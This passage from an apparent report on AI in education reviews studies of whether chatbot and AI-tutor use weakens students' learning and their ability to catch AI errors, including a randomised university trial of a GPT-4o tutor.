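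There is little evidence from universities. None of these experiments tested whether a university course helped students catch more errors in their own coursework. Most lasted a single session, and the best evidence on incentives comes from puzzles that take a minute to solve. A researcher whose reputation is at stake may check more carefully than someone solving a puzzle for 20 cents, but the researcher also has far more to check.

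### Whether AI use weakens the knowledge that checking needs

Beginners have particular trouble with AI errors because they often have nothing to compare them with. Stevens News, from Stevens Institute of Technology, describes a study of people learning with a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong information. Those who encountered its errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those who did not. Some judged the chatbot's answers by what they already knew about the subject, which is a poor test for a beginner.

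Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, give further reasons why learners miss errors. They trust the chatbot too much, have too much to think about at once, and put short-term gains first. More knowledge would help with the mental overload and perhaps with the excessive trust. But if using AI makes students learn less, they will also be worse at checking it later.

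The most worrying evidence for this comes from *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a randomised trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues at a large US public university. In autumn 2025, they studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors, and randomly chose which instructors' students would get an AI tutor based on GPT-4o. Each of these instructors selected the course materials the tutor drew on, and could choose whether it explained things directly or guided students towards the answer.

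Random assignment matters here because an instructor's choices about AI are otherwise hard to separate from the instructor, the institution and the course, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* A simple comparison of courses with and without AI would mix the effects of all of these.

Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. First-generation students' estimated losses were more than twice those of other students.

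Participation in online course activities, including discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, fell even more, by 0.90 standard deviations. Grades may have fallen because students did less of the work and so learned less, or because they lost marks for work they did not submit. Only learning less would make them worse at checking AI. A supervised test of the same material for all students would help to distinguish the two explanations.

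The result may depend on the tool and how people use it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), by contrast, found that AI tools designed by instructors raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations. Most of the scores came from supervised pen-and-paper exams, which are better evidence of knowledge than final grades. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59.

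*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) also contrasts the university trial with a study that found tentative signs that a little AI-supported maths practice helped struggling middle-school pupils.

Walker and colleagues' review covers more of the literature. Their repository held 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026, but only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. They conclude that AI is more likely to support learning when students use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, although neither use helps consistently.

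Two individual studies show the difference. In a Canadian experiment with only 24 students, beginners who had ChatGPT write complete programs did well on the task but understood little of the solution. In the other, 211 US undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with or without AI. Those with AI knew more immediately afterwards and a week later, and the gains lasted better among students who had mainly used it for explanations than among those who had it draft their essays. But the students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning.

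A tool does not have to withhold answers. In a study of 199 US college students, those who immediately received the answer and an explanation later scored higher than those who first had to work through encouragement and hints. But in an earlier study of Turkish high-school students, students did better with a hint-based tutor than with an ordinary chatbot. The quality of the explanation may matter more than when the student sees it.

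The university trial only partly fits this distinction, because grades fell even though its tool was a tutor rather than an essay writer. Liu and colleagues classified about 74% of students' requests as seeking information, explanations or solutions, but that category includes both asking why a method works and asking for the answer to a problem. About 11% of requests were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. A university that offers a tutor could test whether students learn more when the tutor first asks for their attempt.

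Being able to check AI output may help people learn. In another study in the review, 179 undergraduates, mostly in engineering, spent three days learning about machine learning. Those who were better at prompting ChatGPT and at filtering and verifying its output gained more from having access to it, while grades and prior knowledge made no difference. The researchers did not assign these skills at random, so other differences between the students, such as patience, may explain the result.

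Heavy AI use may make people worse at checking, but this is an inference, because no study here followed the same students from AI use through to a test of how well they catch errors. The possibility still raises the question of when to teach checking. SDSU teaches its course in the first year, when students know least about their subjects and can mainly learn to check whether references exist. In the third year, a chemistry student could practise on a faulty lab analysis, and a history student on a misleading summary of a source they have already read. Goldberg and colleagues mention interest in adding versions for particular disciplines, which would suit such exercises.
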